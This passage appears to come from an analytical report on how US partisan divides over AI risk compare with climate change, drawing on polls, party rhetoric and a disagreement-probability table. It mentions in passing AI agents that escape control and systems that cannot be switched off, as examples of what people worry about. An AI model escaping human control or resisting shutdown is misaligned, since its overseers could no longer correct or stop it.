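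The change differs from company to company. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of company reputations, which Axios publishes, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, while Anthropic's was only one point. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute may have improved its reputation among some Democrats who otherwise distrust AI companies, though the poll did not collect reasons for the scores.

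The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of AI catastrophe. If Ruth cites a warning from OpenAI's chief executive to a Democratic friend, the friend may discount it because she distrusts the company, perhaps suspecting it of advertising how powerful its product is. A Republican might find the same warning more persuasive.

### What politicians have told their supporters

Politicians on both sides have criticised AI. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have attacked AI as a threat to working people. In September, Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence.

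In *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (The American Prospect, 2025), a campaign group urged the party to oppose AI companies over jobs, energy use and the help they give to authoritarian government. The article argues that progress in AI has slowed and that investors may soon lose patience, and it does not warn of a catastrophe. A Democrat persuaded by it would distrust AI companies and might also dismiss the idea that their systems could escape control.

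Trump linked AI warnings to climate change much more directly. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates his first posts calling AI risks a hoax to Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes another post, in which he wrote that those warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* reproduces a further post, in which he blamed the "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left" and likened it to their "Global Warming Scam".

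Republicans who dismiss climate change can dismiss AI risk too without examining the new argument. Some campaigners avoid comparing the two because it might put conservatives off, but the president now makes the comparison himself, so avoiding it may no longer do much good.

Republicans, including Trump, have also sent weaker or conflicting signals. The day after Trump's first posts, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump meant that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Many people who worry about AI would agree with that. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies on policing themselves, which is hard to reconcile with calling AI concerns a hoax. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* ("Two-thirds of Americans reject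 new data centres") reports that some Republican candidates have distanced themselves from the administration's approach to AI, mainly over data centres, ahead of November's elections.

It is too early to tell whether Trump's posts changed what Republicans believe. Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, so many people answered before they could have heard of the posts. ABC's poll, four weeks later, found a wider partisan gap in serious concern about extinction, 16 points compared with nine in Politico's. But the two polls asked different questions and defined each side differently. Chance alone could also explain the seven-point difference if each side in each poll had about 650 people.

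### Conversations between people of different parties

A search found no study that recorded the politics of both people in conversations about climate change, so researchers don't know how much climate silence comes from people avoiding relatives who vote differently. The existing evidence is indirect. The climate activists in Fine's study often named possible conflict as an obstacle, and a person who knows how a relative votes can guess fairly well whether conflict is likely.

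A simple calculation shows how much better that guess is on climate than on AI. If a share p of one group agrees with a statement and a share q of another group does, a random pair with one person from each will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Ninety percent of Democrats and 28% of Republicans say humans are the main cause of warming, so a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would disagree 68% of the time. The table compares this rate with the rate for ABC's question on whether the risk of extinction from AI is high.

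| Pair | Disagree on human-caused warming | Disagree on high extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats | 18% | 48% |
| Two Republicans | 40% | 36% |
| One of each | 68% | 45% |

Two Democrats can usually expect to agree about climate, while a Democrat talking to a Republican should expect an argument. On AI, two Democrats are slightly more likely to disagree than a Democrat and a Republican are. If Ruth is a Democrat and Sam is a Republican, Ruth can infer very little from his party about how he will react to her story about escaped agents. She has less reason to avoid talking with him about AI than about climate, but she also can't be as sure that her Democratic friends will agree with her.

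Many families share their politics, so relatives are not random pairs. The calculation also counts someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction as disagreeing with someone who sees a high one, though the two might have a friendly conversation.

The way a speaker introduces AI could matter more than the listener's party. Keeping AI under human control is one of the safest openings, since majorities of both parties in the October AP-NORC poll thought it highly important that the government ensure this. Inequality is much riskier. In ABC's poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it, a 30-point gap that is nearly twice the one on extinction. Campaigners who start with near-term harms because these seem less extreme may therefore begin on a more partisan subject. Job loss falls in between. Most people in both parties expect AI to eliminate many jobs,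 but Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about their own job or hours.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI's environmental effects roughly doubled in a year. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported a 13-point gap in 2025. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The gap may have grown because the question links AI to the environment, a subject on which the parties were already divided.

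Opinion on data centres is less partisan than that. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in a summer survey opposed new ones nearby. Ruth and Sam could probably agree to oppose one at the end of their road, as long as she brought up the noise and the electricity bill before carbon emissions.

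Even on climate, party division may not prevent relatives from listening to each other. In April 2026, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication found that 69% of registered voters trusted family and friends for information about global warming, nearly as many as trusted climate scientists (71%). These voters may, however, have been thinking of relatives who agree with them. Half of conservative Republicans wanted to hear less about global warming from political candidates, but they may react differently to relatives, who aren't asking for their vote. Conservative parents in the North Carolina study did not resist their children's influence.

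Researchers could measure the effect of party division directly by asking people to list everyone they talked to in the past month, say how each person votes, and mark which conversations included climate change or AI. If party division keeps people quiet, climate should come up less often with listeners from the other party, and the difference should be smaller for AI. Repeating the survey every year would show whether people begin to avoid talking about AI with the other party too.

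### Whether AI is following climate's path

AI resembles climate at an earlier stage, which is one reason to expect it to become as divisive. The 16-point party gap on extinction risk is the same size as the 2003 gap on human-caused warming, which nearly doubled in the next five years. Some gaps on AI have also grown faster than climate's did. The gap in confidence in AI companies widened by 11 points in about 18 months, whereas between 1997 and 2008 the parties moved apart by about three points a year on whether the effects of warming had begun.

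But the party that worries more about AI has already changed once, from Republicans under Joe Biden to Democrats under Trump, and it may depend on who is president. The party gap in confidence in the government to regulate AI reversed even more sharply. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence, and by February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. Partisans seem to distrust regulation when the other party is in charge of it. The climate gap stayed wide under Trump, Biden and Trump again, but nobody can tell whether the division over AI will last in the same way until a Democrat is next president.

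Comparing AI with climate may make party division over AI seem more likely than it is. If Heninger is right that environmentalism is unusually partisan, climate is an extreme case, and most subjects do not divide the parties as much. So far, the public does not clearly trust either party more on AI. In ABC's October poll, 26% trusted Democrats more on the subject, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. In an April poll that made voters choose, reported in Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

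Evidence from other countries would help show how much of the division comes from the subject itself and how much from American parties, but there is little such evidence for AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that found beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. The study suggests that politicians could easily exploit those differences. However, it only concerns the economy, and people who disagree about AI's effect on wages may still agree that no company should build an AI system it cannot switch off.

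The parties seem to be dividing over AI companies and AI's environmental effects, where existing loyalties apply most easily. The evidence that they are dividing over catastrophe itself is weaker, since 24% of Republicans still saw a high risk of extinction four weeks after the president called it a hoax. Few Americans can have changed party over AI, because so few voters in Jain's poll named it as a top issue. A gap that widened now would therefore be better evidence of party cues than the climate gap was. ABC could test this by repeating its extinction question after the November elections. If party cues are taking effect, the Republican share should fall while the Democratic share holds or rises, and the change should be largest among the MAGA Republicans who already approve of how Trump handles AI.
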